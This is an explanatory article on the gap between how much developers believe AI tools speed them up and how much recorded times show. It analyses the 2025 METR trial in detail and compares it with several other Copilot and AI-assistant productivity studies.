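# Perceived and measured speedups from AI assistance

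## What counts as a speedup, and two ways to get the figure

People who work with AI tools often report that the tools make them faster. Much of the research on these reports concerns software developers. The gain people report is their *perceived speedup*, and the gain found by comparing recorded times with and without AI is the *measured speedup*. The two can differ even in direction. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial run for METR, a research organization that measures what AI systems can do. The experienced programmers in the trial believed that AI had cut their time by 20%, but it had added 19%.

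Suppose a developer says AI makes her twice as fast. To check this, we need to know what she means by it, how long her work takes with AI, and how long the same work would have taken without it. What she means is a matter of wording and arithmetic, but the time without AI is harder to determine because she can't do the same work for the first time both with and without AI.

### Time change and speed multiplier

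Becker and colleagues express the effect of AI as a percentage change in time:

time change = (time with AI ÷ time without AI) − 1

A task that takes ten hours unaided and eight with AI has a time change of -20%. Negative values are savings and positive values mean that AI slowed the work down. The other common measure turns the fraction over:

speed multiplier = time without AI ÷ time with AI

Ten hours over eight gives 1.25x. METR (2026), in a note on how AI changes people's choice of tasks, uses this ratio under the name "uplift", a word that turns up often in the field. To get from one measure to the other, add one to the time change and take the reciprocal: 1 ÷ (1 − 0.20) = 1.25. Some common values, with their meaning for a task that takes eight hours unaided:

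| Time change | Speed multiplier | The eight-hour task now takes |
|---|---|---|
| -75% | 4x | 2 h |
| -67% | 3x | 2 h 40 min |
| -50% | 2x | 4 h |
| -20% | 1.25x | 6 h 24 min |
| -17% | 1.2x | 6 h 40 min |
| 0% | 1x | 8 h |
| +19% | 0.84x | 9 h 31 min |

A time saving cannot exceed 100%, but a speed multiplier has no upper limit, so very large multipliers differ by only a few percentage points when expressed as time saved.

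"20% less time", "20% faster" and "20% more output" are different claims. Someone who needs 20% less time works at 1.25x. "Faster", taken literally, describes a rate, so 20% faster is 1.2x and saves only 17% of the time. "20% more output" is a count of finished things, and it matches "20% faster" only if the person works the same hours and the things stay the same size. The size may change, since Becker and colleagues point out that AI can lead developers to write wordier code that does the same job, or to split one change into several smaller ones. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reports that its engineers contributed eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in an earlier period, and says this almost certainly overstates the true gain in productivity.

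Confusing "20% less time" with "20% faster" makes little difference, but at 50% the same mistake is the difference between 2x and 1.5x, and at 80% between 5x and 1.8x. Researchers make it too. In *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity*, Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues (2023) timed freelance programmers on a small web-server task in 2022. Those with GitHub Copilot, an assistant that suggests code, took 71 minutes on average and those without it took 161, a time saving of 55.8%. The researchers also describe the result as "55.8% faster" and as a 55.8% increase in productivity, but the programmers with Copilot worked at 2.26x the rate, which is 126% faster. Becker and colleagues admit in a footnote that calling a time saving a speedup is a "mild abuse of language". Their programmers forecast a 24% time saving, and a later METR survey gives the perceived gain from that trial as about 32%.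 The two numbers agree, since 1 ÷ 0.76 is 1.32, but a reader who saw them in different places could easily take them for two findings.

Companies rarely explain how to convert their productivity figures into speedups. Anthropic has reported that its employees use Claude in 60% of their work and, by their own account, achieve a "50% productivity boost". This could mean that they produce 50% more per hour, a 1.5x speedup that cuts eight hours of work to five hours and twenty minutes, or that they take 50% less time, a 2x speedup that cuts it to four hours.

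Averaging people's multipliers can overstate how much time they save as a group. If two colleagues each have an eight-hour task, and one works at 4x with AI while the other gains nothing, their average multiplier is 2.5x. But their total time falls from sixteen hours to ten, which is a speedup of 1.6x. Becker and colleagues met a version of this problem when they asked outside experts to predict their result. The experts forecast the ratio of unaided time to aided time, while the paper reports the change in time, and a person's best guess about a ratio need not be the reciprocal of their best guess about the inverse ratio. Medians largely avoid the problem, because the same person's answer is in the middle after everyone's answers are converted.

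### Asking people

The easier way to get a figure is to ask people for an estimate, either before or after the work. An estimate made beforehand is a *forecast*. In the METR trial, each programmer listed real tasks on a software project and estimated how long each would take with and without AI. One task was to fix a text-processing tool that treated each exclamation mark in "HAPPY BIRTHDAY!!!" as a separate sentence. The programmer expected the fix to take an hour without AI and 45 minutes with it, a forecast time change of -25%. The researchers then assigned the task to the group for which AI was not allowed. The programmer finished it in 24 minutes, and nobody knows how long it would have taken with AI.

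For a person who does use AI, the missing number is the *counterfactual time*, which is how long the same work would have taken without it. A *retrospective estimate*, made after the work, requires the person to imagine that time. Peng and colleagues asked the programmers who had used Copilot how much faster they had finished than they would have without it. They also showed a one-minute demonstration video to the group that had worked without Copilot and asked them a version of the question, so that group's answers were close to pure guesses.

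Surveys usually ask about work in general. In *An Empirical Study of Generative AI Adoption in Software Engineering* (2025), respondents estimated how long a task that once took eight hours takes them now. Answers of six, four and two hours correspond to speedups of 1.33x, 2x and 4x. Of the 82 respondents with ten or more years' experience, an estimated 37% chose four hours and 31% chose two. Because the question gives the eight-hour baseline, respondents don't have to estimate it themselves, but they do have to imagine a typical task instead of considering their actual work. The paper warns that the answers reflect a subjective sense of time and may be biased toward optimism or toward what respondents think they ought to say.

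One study suggests that people can get a speedup wrong by misjudging how long work takes with AI, as well as how long it would take without it. Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *The efficiency-gain illusion*, gave people small chores such as arithmetic and proofreading, and had a separate group predict how long the chores would take. The predictions were about right for unaided work, at 99 seconds against a recorded 94, but only half the real time for work with an AI chatbot, at 43 seconds against 86. These were forecasts about chores lasting a minute or two, so they are a poor guide to how well a developer remembers a week of programming.

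### Recording times

The other way to get the figure, which takes more effort, is to time the work. Peng and colleagues started the clock when a programmer received a copy of the task and stopped it when the submitted code first passed all twelve tests. In the METR trial, the programmers logged their own time on each task, and the researchers compared the logs with screen recordings. These logs are still self-reports, but they record time the programmers had just worked, so nobody had to guess how long a task would have taken without AI.

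Accurate timing records are not enough to measure the overall speedup from AI. A company might time every task its developers do and find that those done with AI now go ten times as fast as before. But developers use AI where they expect it to help, so those tasks differ from the rest. METR (2026), in a note on estimating time savings from transcripts of AI coding sessions, gives this as one reason why a 10x saving on such tasks overstates the overall gain. If those tasks used to take two hours of an eight-hour day, the day's work now takes 6.2 hours, an overall speedup of 1.29x. A distortion that arises because the people or tasks in a study differ from those left out is called a *selection effect*.

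A *randomized trial* deals with much of this by letting chance decide who or what gets AI. Peng and colleagues randomly assigned 45 people to use Copilot and 50 to work without it. Becker and colleagues instead randomized 246 tasks from 16 programmers, using what amounted to a coin flip after the programmer had listed and described each task. Hard tasks are then equally likely to end up in either group, so a difference in average time that is too large to be luck must come from AI or from something else that comes with being in the AI group.

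A *confidence interval* shows how much of a result luck could explain. If researchers reran a study many times and computed a 95% interval each time, about 95 in every 100 of those intervals would contain the true effect. The METR trial's +19% has an interval from +2% to +39%. The whole interval is above zero, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the slowdown, though its size remains quite uncertain. In a follow-up trial, METR (2026) estimated a time change of -18% for the programmers who had returned from the original study, with an interval from -38% to +9%. That interval includes zero, so the data fit a large saving, no effect or a small slowdown. Peng and colleagues give a range of 21% to 89% less time, which looks much wider when converted to speedups, from 1.27x to about 9x.

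A confidence interval accounts for chance variation, but not for who agreed to take part or which tasks they submitted. In METR's follow-up, some developers declined to join because they did not want to work without AI, and between 30% and 50% of those who did join told the researchers they had held back some tasks for the same reason. Randomizing the remaining tasks does not correct for the missing ones. Dropout can have a similar effect. Only 35 people in each of Peng and colleagues' groups finished, and the average times describe only them. If the people who gave up were mostly slow, and more of them gave up without Copilot, the trial understates Copilot's effect on that task.

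### The perception gap

The *perception gap* is the difference between perceived and measured speedup for the same people and the same work. Suppose the developer who says she is twice as fast joins a trial, and her recorded times give a time change of -20%. She perceived a change of -50%, so the gap is 30 percentage points. Dividing the multipliers instead, 2 by 1.25, shows that she overstated her speed by a factor of 1.6.

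The choice between subtracting and using a ratio matters more as claims grow. Had she claimed 5x and the records shown 2x, subtraction would again give 30 points (-80% against -50%), but she would have overstated her speed by a factor of 2.5. The ratio is safer for large multipliers. Percentage points also need to be labelled as time or speed, because 2x and 1.25x differ by 30 points in time but by 75 in speed ("100% faster" against "25% faster"). METR describes the gap in its 2025 trial as 40 percentage points of time, which is a ratio of about 1.5. Yu and colleagues subtract seconds, comparing a predicted saving of 55.7 with a real one of 7.5. This works for chores of similar length but doesn't apply to a day's programming.

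Neither form captures whether the faster work was worth more, since AI also draws people toward tasks that they would once have skipped.

Self-reports deserve attention partly because better figures are scarce. METR calls surveys cheap, broad and easy to run inside AI companies, and calls trials very expensive; its first trial paid programmers $150 an hour. Wittig, Mailach and Siegmund (2026), in *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results*, reviewed 45 papers and industry reports on AI coding assistants and found that 26 used surveys and 12 ran experiments. They recorded the direction of 167 productivity results, 90 based on developers' perceptions and 77 on objective measures. About 71% of the perceived results favored AI, compared with 55% of the objective ones. This difference is suggestive, but it is not a perception gap in the sense above because it compares different people doing different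 work. Part of it may come from how the survey questions are worded. Wittig and colleagues note that someone who disagrees that AI improved her productivity may mean that it made no difference or that it slowed her down, and many surveys can't distinguish the two.

AI companies also use self-reports to judge whether their own models are speeding up AI research. If they are, each generation of models could help to build the next one sooner. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, Anthropic based its February 2026 judgment on this question primarily on a survey of 16 of its staff, because its models had reached the top of most of the tests it would otherwise have used. The system card for a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, which describes the model and its safety tests, again lists Anthropic's internal survey results among the evaluations of autonomy.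 It also reports a productivity uplift of 4x. Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, considers what that figure could mean in its post *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*. On one straightforward reading, Anthropic would be as well off without the AI if its technical staff could do four hours of work in every hour, at the same quality and without tiring.

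## Comparing estimates with recorded times: the 2025 METR trial

In its 2025 trial, METR collected forecasts, retrospective estimates and recorded times from the same people for the same set of tasks, so we can calculate a perception gap. How reliable that gap is depends on where each number came from.

### The programmers and their tasks

Becker and colleagues recruited people who already worked on large open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and offer to improve. They searched the code-hosting site GitHub, posted in online programming communities and asked people they knew. Fifty-one programmers filled in an interest form, and the results cover 16 of them. On average, these 16 had worked on their project for five years and had made about 1,500 changes to it. The projects were about ten years old, averaged 1.1 million lines of code, and had strict standards for new contributions.

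Each programmer supplied a list of jobs that the project needed anyway, typically bugs to fix and features to add, and split up large ones so that each piece would take two hours or less if possible. Peng and colleagues instead had everyone write the same small web server from scratch. Real jobs are closer to programmers' daily work, but no two are alike, so METR's researchers needed some measure of how hard each one was.

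The expected speedup comes from the programmers' two forecasts of how long each task would take, one without AI tools and one with AI tools used "to the best of your ability". They made both forecasts before the task was randomly assigned to a group, so the assignment could not influence them. They also could not redefine a task after learning its group, although some tasks were described loosely enough to leave room to do more or less. The programmers completed 136 tasks in the AI group and 110 in the no-AI group.

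In the AI group, programmers could use any AI tool they liked, or none. In the no-AI group, they could use ordinary search engines but no generative AI. The main tool was Cursor Pro, a code editor with a built-in chatbot and an "agent" that can search and edit files and run commands. Most of the time it ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet or Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which were among the best models for programming in early 2025. The researchers gave each programmer basic training in Cursor on a half-hour call. Before the trial, 93% of the programmers had used chatbots such as ChatGPT, but only 44% had used Cursor.

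The programmers then did the tasks in whatever order they chose, sometimes working on several at once. When the code for a task was ready, they submitted it for review by another contributor, as they normally would, and made any changes the reviewer asked for. They logged the time they actively worked before and after the review, leaving out the days spent waiting for a reviewer, and the sum of the two is the recorded time for the task. The researchers also asked programmers to record their screens. After the last task, each programmer did an exit interview and filled in a survey, which included the question used for the retrospective estimate.

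The researchers also asked outsiders to predict the result while the trial was still running. They gave 34 economics experts and 54 machine learning experts a description of the trial and paid them for accuracy, up to $50 for most of them.

### The estimates and the result

| Source of the figure | Time change | Speed multiplier | Recorded time ÷ expected time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economics experts | -39% | 1.64x | 1.95 |
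| Machine learning experts | -38% | 1.61x | 1.92 |
| Programmers' forecasts | -24% | 1.32x | 1.57 |
| Programmers' retrospective estimates | -20% | 1.25x | 1.49 |
| Recorded times | +19% (95% interval +2% to +39%) | 0.84x | |

If a task takes 100 minutes without AI, the average programmer would estimate afterward that it took 80 minutes with AI, but the recorded times imply 119. The difference is 39 percentage points, which METR rounds to 40. Work with AI took about 1.5 times as long as the programmers thought (119 ÷ 80).

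All four groups of estimates were too optimistic, the experts' most of all. The experts' briefing understated the programmers' experience with Cursor, saying that only 25% had used it before, so overestimating that experience does not explain the experts' error. The programmers' forecasts missed the recorded result by 43 percentage points, and their estimate after doing the work was only four points closer.

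### Why the slowdown is 19% and not 34%

The average recorded time was 34% longer in the AI group than in the no-AI group. Becker and colleagues instead report 19%, because the coin toss happened to put slightly harder tasks in the AI group. Before the toss, the programmers' forecasts of how long tasks would take without AI averaged 116 minutes for those later assigned to the AI group and 106 minutes for the rest. A difference of that size often arises by chance, but it inflates the 34% figure. Dividing 1.34 by the ratio of the forecasts (116 ÷ 106, or 1.09) gives about 1.22, so unequal difficulty accounts for most of the drop from 34% to 19%.

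The researchers made the adjustment with a regression, a method for estimating the effect of one factor while holding others fixed. Theirs has this form:

log(recorded time) = a + b × (1 if AI was available, 0 if not) + d × log(forecast time without AI) + leftover variation

The number *b* measures how much longer or shorter a task takes when AI is available, compared with another task that has the same forecast. The researchers use logarithms because tasks take from a few minutes to many hours, and AI is more likely to change their times by a similar proportion than by the same number of minutes. Adding on a logarithmic scale is the same as multiplying on the ordinary one, so raising *e* to the power *b* gives a multiplier. In this trial *b* is about 0.17, which gives 1.19, or 19% more time. The interval around *b* runs from about 0.02 to 0.33, which converts to +2% and +39%. Because of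 this conversion, the reported interval extends further above 19% than below it.

Logarithms also reduce the influence of a few very long tasks, which may be why the regression gives 19% when the rough correction above gives 22%. The adjustment works even if the forecasts are consistently too high or too low, as long as they are higher for harder tasks, which they were in this trial.

### What the programmers got right

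The correlation between forecast and recorded times was 0.64 in the AI group and 0.59 in the no-AI group. The programmers could therefore tell long tasks from short ones fairly well, and no worse when AI was involved.

The programmers also had some idea of where AI would help. Becker and colleagues grouped the tasks by how much time the programmers had forecast AI would save. AI did not slow the programmers down on tasks where they had forecast a saving of a third or more, and the slowdown grew as the forecast saving shrank. The researchers warn that the trial was too small for firm conclusions about such subsets. Still, the pattern suggests that programmers' forecasts may be useful for deciding which tasks to give to AI even when, as in this trial, they wrongly predict that AI will save time on average.

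The programmers forecast how long each task would take with and without AI, so we can check which kind of forecast was wrong. Tasks averaged two hours overall and took 34% longer in the AI group, which implies averages of about 135 minutes in the AI group and 101 minutes in the no-AI group. For tasks in the no-AI group, the programmers had forecast 106 minutes without AI, which was only about 5% too high. For tasks in the AI group, they had forecast 87 minutes with AI, and the work took 55% longer. On average, then, they forecast their time without AI fairly accurately but badly underestimated their time with it. Yu and colleagues found the same pattern in much smaller tasks. When a programmer forecasts a saving from AI, the forecast of the time with AI is therefore the first thing to question.

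### How they arrived at the 20%

The retrospective estimate is weaker evidence of what the programmers believed than the forecasts are. It comes from one exit survey question, which asked "How much did AI decrease or increase the time it took you" to finish the tasks in the trial. The instructions told programmers to enter 2 if AI had made them twice as fast, 0.5 if twice as slow, and 1 if it made no difference. Becker and colleagues then averaged the answers, giving more weight to programmers who had completed more tasks.

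Each forecast was a pair of times for one task, while the retrospective estimate was a single number for a month or two of work. A programmer may therefore have given too much weight to recent or memorable tasks when making the retrospective estimate. The exit interviews took place between one day and about six weeks after a programmer's last task, so some had plenty of time to forget. Because the questions differ so much, the change from 24% in the forecasts to 20% in the retrospective estimates is weak evidence of whether the programmers learned anything.

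The survey also asked for a speed multiplier, while the trial reports a change in time. Becker and colleagues write that they averaged the "ratios of times" that the programmers reported, which leaves some doubt about whether they converted each answer to a time first. The order matters because averaging multipliers can overstate the time saved. For example, multipliers of 2 and 0.5 average to 1.25, a time saving of 20%, but the corresponding times average to a 25% increase.

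The instructions may have encouraged optimism too. The introductory document welcomed programmers to the "METR Human Uplift Pilot", and the recruitment text suggested they might like to know "if AI actually speeds you up". A programmer with no clear impression either way could reasonably have guessed that the expected answer was a speedup. The researchers could have reduced these problems by asking for an estimate after each task.

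The programmers' forecasts nevertheless give us a reason to doubt the 20% saving they estimated. Tasks in the AI group took about 135 minutes on average. If that was a 20% saving, the same tasks would have taken about 169 minutes without AI, but the programmers had forecast 116. The tasks probably weren't much harder than they looked, because random assignment gave the no-AI group a similar mix, and those tasks took about as long as forecast.

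### Checking the recorded times

The recorded times come from the programmers' own logs, which could produce a false slowdown if programmers logged their time more generously when they used AI. To test this, Becker and colleagues measured the length of the screen recordings for the tasks that had them. The slowdown was 25% by that measure and 24% by the programmers' logs for the same tasks.

METR paid $150 an hour in both groups, so any incentive to stretch out the work would distort the comparison only if programmers found it easier to work slowly with AI than without it. Becker and colleagues considered paying a bonus for finished tasks, but worried that programmers would cut tasks into smaller pieces or lower their standards.

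The researchers also repeated the analysis in several ways to see whether the slowdown depended on particular choices they had made:

| Analysis | Slowdown |
|---|---|
| Main regression | 19% |
| Simple ratio of average times | 34% |
| Leaving out 25 early tasks assigned by a different random method | 20% |
| Only programmers who dropped no assigned tasks by accident | 21% |
| Only programmers who used similar editors with and without AI | 24% |
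| Extreme assumptions about missing review times | 14% and 23% |

The last row concerns the roughly 12% of tasks that nobody had reviewed by the end of the trial. For these, the main analysis uses the average time that other tasks in the same group needed after review, which was 15 minutes in the AI group and 9 in the no-AI group. The researchers also tried assuming an hour for one group and nothing for the other, and then the reverse, and the slowdown remained both times. They also checked for cheating and found that programmers had used AI in three of 54 recorded tasks where it was not allowed.

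These checks make it unlikely that a quirk of the time logs or the regression produced the slowdown, but they don't address the group's limited size and variety.

### Sixteen people and a narrow margin

The trial has 246 tasks but only 16 programmers, one of whom completed 28 tasks while another completed two. Becker and colleagues estimate that AI slowed down 75% of the programmers, though the estimate for any one person is based on few tasks.

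The small number of people matters for the confidence interval. If some programmers gain from AI and others lose, we learn less about programmers in general from ten tasks by one person than from one task by each of ten people. The main interval does not account for this, which the researchers argue is appropriate because they assigned AI by task and did not pick the programmers at random. They also tried methods that do account for it. Two gave similar intervals, and a third, which repeatedly redraws programmers from the sample and then tasks from each programmer, gave a somewhat wider one. The main interval stops only two points above zero, so even a small widening could bring it to zero.

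The computer scientist Ben Recht (2025), in *Are developers finally out of a job*, goes further and calls the error bars "made up". He objects to calling the study a randomized controlled trial, since the same 16 people worked both with and without AI, with no separate control group. This is partly a dispute about words, because the trial does have a control group of tasks. But comparing tasks is only fair if the time a task takes depends on its own assignment and not on what the programmer did before it. Recht points out that the programmers chose their own order. They might have become quicker with a new tool after using it several times, or been tired by the fourth task of the day.

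Becker and colleagues concede part of this point. If programmers tended to do the no-AI tasks while they were fresh, the AI tasks would look slow even if AI had helped. None of the programmers reported working this way, but the researchers did not track the programmers' whole working day and can't rule it out. They could have prevented the problem by randomizing the task order, but that would have made the work less like the programmers' normal routine.

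Recht's other main complaint is that the regression assumes AI changes everyone's time by the same proportion, and that the leftover variation has nothing to do with whether AI was available. Neither assumption is literally true. Because AI access was assigned at random, *b* still estimates the average difference between the groups on the logarithmic scale, even if AI helps some people and hinders others. Converting that average into "19% more time" does require the second assumption. Becker and colleagues also tried a version with a separate baseline for each programmer, and again found a slowdown.

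Recht would prefer a plain summary of the average times and their spread in each group. The slowdown would remain, since the plain averages give the 34% figure. He also asked METR to release the data so others could run their own checks, and METR has since published the full dataset. Recht doubts the number but accepts that expert programmers are poor at predicting how long tasks will take and that people are far too optimistic about the gains from AI coding tools.

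In a note about how it presented the findings, METR (2025) also explains that the evidence for the gap between belief and reality is stronger than the evidence for the slowdown. The end of the confidence interval most favorable to AI is a 2% increase in time, which is close to no effect but far from what the programmers forecast or remembered. If that were the true change, their retrospective estimate would still be 22 points too optimistic, and their work with AI would have taken about 1.28 times as long as they believed. If AI made no difference, the gap would be 20 points.

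METR considered leading with the gap for this reason. It kept the slowdown in the headline because its researchers trusted the measurement, and because the result did not fit easily with their earlier finding that AI systems could complete tasks that take people an hour or two. They worried that playing down the slowdown would mislead people if they turned out to be overestimating AI.

Another objection is that the programmers were new to Cursor and needed more practice. Becker and colleagues found a similar slowdown after leaving out up to the first eight of each programmer's AI tasks, and they found no clear improvement over the first 50 hours of use. Only one programmer appeared to have more than 50 hours of experience, and AI seemed to save that person about 25% of their time. After the paper came out, a second programmer told the researchers they had misreported their own experience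 and had used Cursor for more than 100 hours before the trial. AI had slowed that programmer down, and the estimated time saved for the two together is roughly zero. Two people are too few to show whether long practice with the tool helps.

### Why the programmers kept using AI

Tasks took 19% longer when programmers were allowed to use AI, even though nobody had to use it and anyone who noticed a slowdown could have stopped. Becker and colleagues argue that over-optimism helps to explain this result. The programmers expected AI to save them time, and after the work they still believed it had, so they kept using it where it didn't.

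The researchers consider over-optimism one of five factors likely to have contributed to the slowdown. The other four explain why AI was of limited use: the programmers already knew their projects very well, the projects were large and complicated, the AI lacked unwritten knowledge about how things were done there, and its output was unreliable. The programmers accepted fewer than 44% of Cursor's suggestions. One of them spent at least an hour trying to solve a problem with AI before discarding the result and doing the work by hand. A person with accurate expectations could also lose an hour this way, but would make up for such losses on other tasks. The programmers lost time on average, which suggests that they were choosing badly when to use AI.

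This argument is plausible, but the trial did not test it directly. The researchers did not vary how optimistic people were, and their main evidence that over-optimism was a cause is the gap between the estimates and the recorded times. The results grouped by how much time programmers expected AI to save offer some support. The programmers could have avoided much of the slowdown by using AI only where they expected a large benefit, yet in the recordings they used it on about five out of six tasks where they could.

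Some programmers told the researchers that being in an experiment had led them to use AI more than was sensible, although those who said they had used it normally did not do clearly better. Others may have accepted slower work because AI made it easier, and the interviews and recordings do not rule this out. But a programmer who knowingly traded speed for ease would have entered a number below 1 in the exit survey, and the average answer was well above 1. So even if ease was part of the attraction, the programmers do not seem to have known that AI was slowing them down.

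### How far the result reaches

Becker and colleagues state that their results do not show that AI fails to speed up most programmers, that it fails to help in other kinds of work, or that using the same tools better would make no difference. They think AI might well save substantial time on small new projects or in unfamiliar code. The tasks in the trial were also smaller than the programmers' usual work and left out activities such as reviewing other people's code and discussing designs.

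The tools in the trial are also out of date, so the +19% is a poor guide to how AI affects programmers' speed now. Most of the tasks date from February and March 2025, and the researchers warned at the time that better models might soon speed up the same people in the same projects. In February 2026, METR wrote that programmers were probably gaining more from AI than they had a year earlier, although its late-2025 experiment gave only weak evidence of how much.

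The perception gap may last longer than the slowdown, because faster tools do not necessarily make people better at judging how much time they save. METR expected the gap to appear in more settings than the slowdown would. But this trial's estimate of the gap's size comes from 16 people, most of them new to the main tool, and one survey question at the end.

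## Checking whether other studies find the same gap

One trial with 16 programmers can't show whether people in general overestimate how much AI speeds them up. Other researchers would need to find the same gap, but few have collected the data to look for it. METR (2026), reporting on a survey of 349 technical workers, wrote that the only study it knew of with survey answers and field experiment results "on the same population and metric" was its own 2025 trial.

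To fit the claim, a study must have the same people give the estimate and do the timed work, and both figures must describe the same quantity, such as time per task. It must also be a field experiment, in which people do their real jobs rather than an exercise devised by researchers. Much of the other evidence on AI and productivity doesn't meet at least one of these conditions, but some of it still helps show whether METR's result was unusual.

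### Programmers who guessed too low

If we drop the requirement for a field experiment, the 2022 test of GitHub Copilot by Peng and colleagues qualifies. The freelancers in that study all wrote the same small web server. Those who used Copilot underestimated its benefit on average, whereas METR's programmers overestimated the benefit of AI. The freelancers estimated afterward that Copilot had raised their productivity by 35%, but the measured time saving was 55.8%.

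Peng and colleagues compare the two percentages directly and call the 35% an underestimate. The comparison is exact only if the freelancers meant 35% less time, and the question may not have made that clear. The researchers describe it once as asking how much faster people had finished and once as asking for a percentage gain or loss in productivity. The freelancers thought they had worked at 1.54x if they meant 35% less time, or at 1.35x if they meant 35% more speed. The measured figure was 2.26x, so they understated their speed by a factor of about 1.5 or 1.7. METR's programmers overstated theirs by a factor of about 1.5.

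The freelancers with Copilot took 71 minutes on average, and the group without it took 161. The Copilot group's estimate of a 35% gain implies that they thought the job would have taken them 96 minutes by hand if they meant 35% more speed, or 110 if they meant 35% less time. The job posting may have encouraged the low guess. It gave about an hour as the maximum time and offered pay on a sliding scale, from $20 for more than two and a half hours to $160 for half an hour or less. Someone who had just spent 71 minutes on a job that was supposed to take an hour at most had little reason to think it would have taken 161 without help.

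METR's programmers had mostly misjudged how long they took with AI. The freelancers had just finished a job where their pay depended on their time, so they probably knew roughly how long they had taken with Copilot. They more likely misjudged how long the task would have taken without it, since they had never done it by hand.

The evidence that the freelancers guessed too low is weaker than the averages suggest. The 95% interval for the time saving runs from 21% to 89%, and it includes their estimate whether they meant time saved or increased speed. If the true saving was 21%, they slightly overestimated it. In METR's trial, by contrast, the programmers' estimate is far outside the interval.

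The group that had worked without Copilot and had only seen a short video about it gave an average estimate of 35%, the same as the group that had worked with it for more than an hour.

The freelancers who had used Copilot seem to have valued it more than the others did, though this did not show up in their estimates of time. The exit survey asked for the highest monthly price at which people would want to hear about Copilot's release. Those who had used it named $27.25 on average and the others $16.91, a statistically significant difference.

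### Trials that asked about something other than time

Workplace trials often ask people whether they like an AI tool or find it useful, then compare the answers with *telemetry*, the activity records that software keeps. Butler, Suh and colleagues (2024) did this in *Dear Diary* with engineers at a large software company. They randomly assigned engineers with little or no Copilot experience either to use it for three weeks or to go without, and followed a third group who already used it. The 106 people who filled in at least one daily diary, completed the final survey and followed their instructions included 35 new Copilot users, 29 people who went without AI and 42 existing users.

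After three weeks with Copilot, engineers' average rating of their agreement that AI coding tools are useful rose from 2.93 to 3.51. Their agreement that they liked using such tools rose from 2.72 to 3.61, while their trust in the tools did not change significantly. Butler and colleagues also compared telemetry from the six weeks before the trial with telemetry from the three weeks of the trial. They subtracted the change in each measure among engineers without Copilot from the change among new Copilot users. They found no significant difference in the amount of code changed, the number of pull requests (code submitted for review), the time pull requests took to close, or the time spent in programming software.

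Even if Copilot did nothing for the engineers' output, their higher ratings of its usefulness don't establish the gap METR found, because they aren't claims to have saved time. Several engineers used Copilot in place of web searches, and others were pleased to have help with comments and documentation. They could find it useful for these things without believing that their week's work went any faster. The telemetry doesn't measure time saved either, since an engineer who spends fewer minutes in programming software may have finished sooner or done less.

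The trial could also have missed a real gain. The *power* of a statistical test is its chance of detecting an effect of a given size if the effect exists. Butler and colleagues put it at 6% for the amount of code changed and 20% for the time taken to close pull requests. They list a power of 100% for the other measures, which is hard to reconcile with their suggestion that the group may have been too small. About a quarter of the engineers assigned to Copilot said they had never used AI during the trial, and about a quarter of those assigned to go without said they had tried it. Many Copilot users also had little chance to write code because of planning, holidays or support duty.

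One engineer wrote in a diary that Copilot's suggestions had made productivity "50% more". Timed tasks could have tested this claim about speed or output, but the trial did not time individual tasks.

*Echoes of AI* (Borg, Hewett and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to pairing self-reports with measured times, and the two agreed in direction. The researchers ran a two-stage experiment in late 2024 with 151 people, nearly all professional developers. In the first stage, participants added a feature to a web application, with or without an AI assistant, and then answered questions about how productive they had felt. The median time was 30.7% shorter with AI. For habitual AI users, the researchers estimate a time saving of 55.9%. These developers also felt more productive by 1.71 standard deviations, a large difference compared with the usual spread between people.

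The self-reports were therefore right that AI users worked faster. We can't tell whether these developers overestimated or underestimated the time saved, because a productivity rating can't be converted into minutes. AI use was not randomly assigned in this stage either, so the AI users may have differed from the others in ways that affected both their speed and their answers.

In the second stage, new developers worked without AI to extend code from the first stage. They were randomly assigned code that had been written either with or without AI. Those given code written with AI finished in a median of 136 minutes, compared with 173 for the others, and rated their productivity at 3.95, compared with 4.06. Neither difference was significant.

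A few individual answers from this stage suggest that how productive developers feel can differ from how quickly they work. One developer worked for four and a half hours and gave the highest possible productivity rating, 5. Another finished in 134 minutes, made many changes in that time, and gave a rating of 2.7, among the lowest. The researchers singled out these people because their ratings were extreme, so they are not typical.

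Other trials also found that speed and favorable opinions rose together. Borg and colleagues describe an experiment by Weber and colleagues in which 24 people completed more requirements per minute with Copilot or a chatbot than with web search, and were more satisfied with the result. *Does AI Save Time on Product Design?* (2026) describes a randomized trial in which people made a fixed series of edits to a social media design. Among those who completed the tasks, AI saved 20% of the time and raised ratings of how easy the work was by 16%. These percentages can't be compared directly, because a rise in ease ratings doesn't correspond to any particular saving in minutes. Product managers saved time on the simpler tasks, while designers saved time only on the most complex one.

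The table compares the main trials in which the same people gave their opinion of AI and had their work measured.

| Study | People and tool | What people reported | What researchers measured | Same quantity? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR's 2025 trial | 16 open-source programmers, mostly using Cursor | 20% less time | 19% more time | Yes |
| Peng and colleagues | 70 freelancers who finished, half with Copilot | 35% gain in productivity | 55.8% less time | Yes, after conversion |
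| Butler and colleagues | 106 engineers, 35 of them new to Copilot | Rating for "useful" up from 2.93 to 3.51 | No significant change in activity records | No |
| Borg and colleagues, first stage | Developers using various assistants (figures for habitual AI users) | Felt productivity up 1.71 standard deviations | 55.9% less time | No |
| *Does AI Save Time on Product Design?* | Product managers and designers using an AI design tool | Tasks rated 16% easier | 20% less time | No |

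Only the studies in the first two rows measured a perception gap in the strict sense, and the two gaps are in opposite directions. METR's statement is correct as worded, because Peng and colleagues set an artificial task, but someone who relied on it alone could miss the best available counterexample. All four programming trials date from the first half of 2025 or earlier, so they are weak evidence about how well people judge the much more capable coding agents of 2026.

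### Comparing different people's results

Reviews of the research cover many more people than these trials and tend to support the idea that self-reports make AI look better than it is. In the review by Wittig and colleagues, 71% of perceived results favored AI, 17% were neutral and 7% were negative. Among objective results, 55% favored AI, 30% were neutral and 14% were negative. A statistical test suggests that chance alone does not explain the difference, but the researchers call the test exploratory because it treats all results as independent, even though some came from the same paper.

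These figures are weaker evidence of a perception gap than a single well-designed paired study. If most surveys went to people who had chosen to use Copilot for new programs, and most timed studies followed veterans working on old ones, the surveys would show larger speedups even if everyone judged their own speed perfectly. Survey answers depend heavily on who responds. Before Butler and colleagues' trial began, 86% of engineers who had used Copilot agreed that AI coding tools were useful in their job, compared with 44% of the others.

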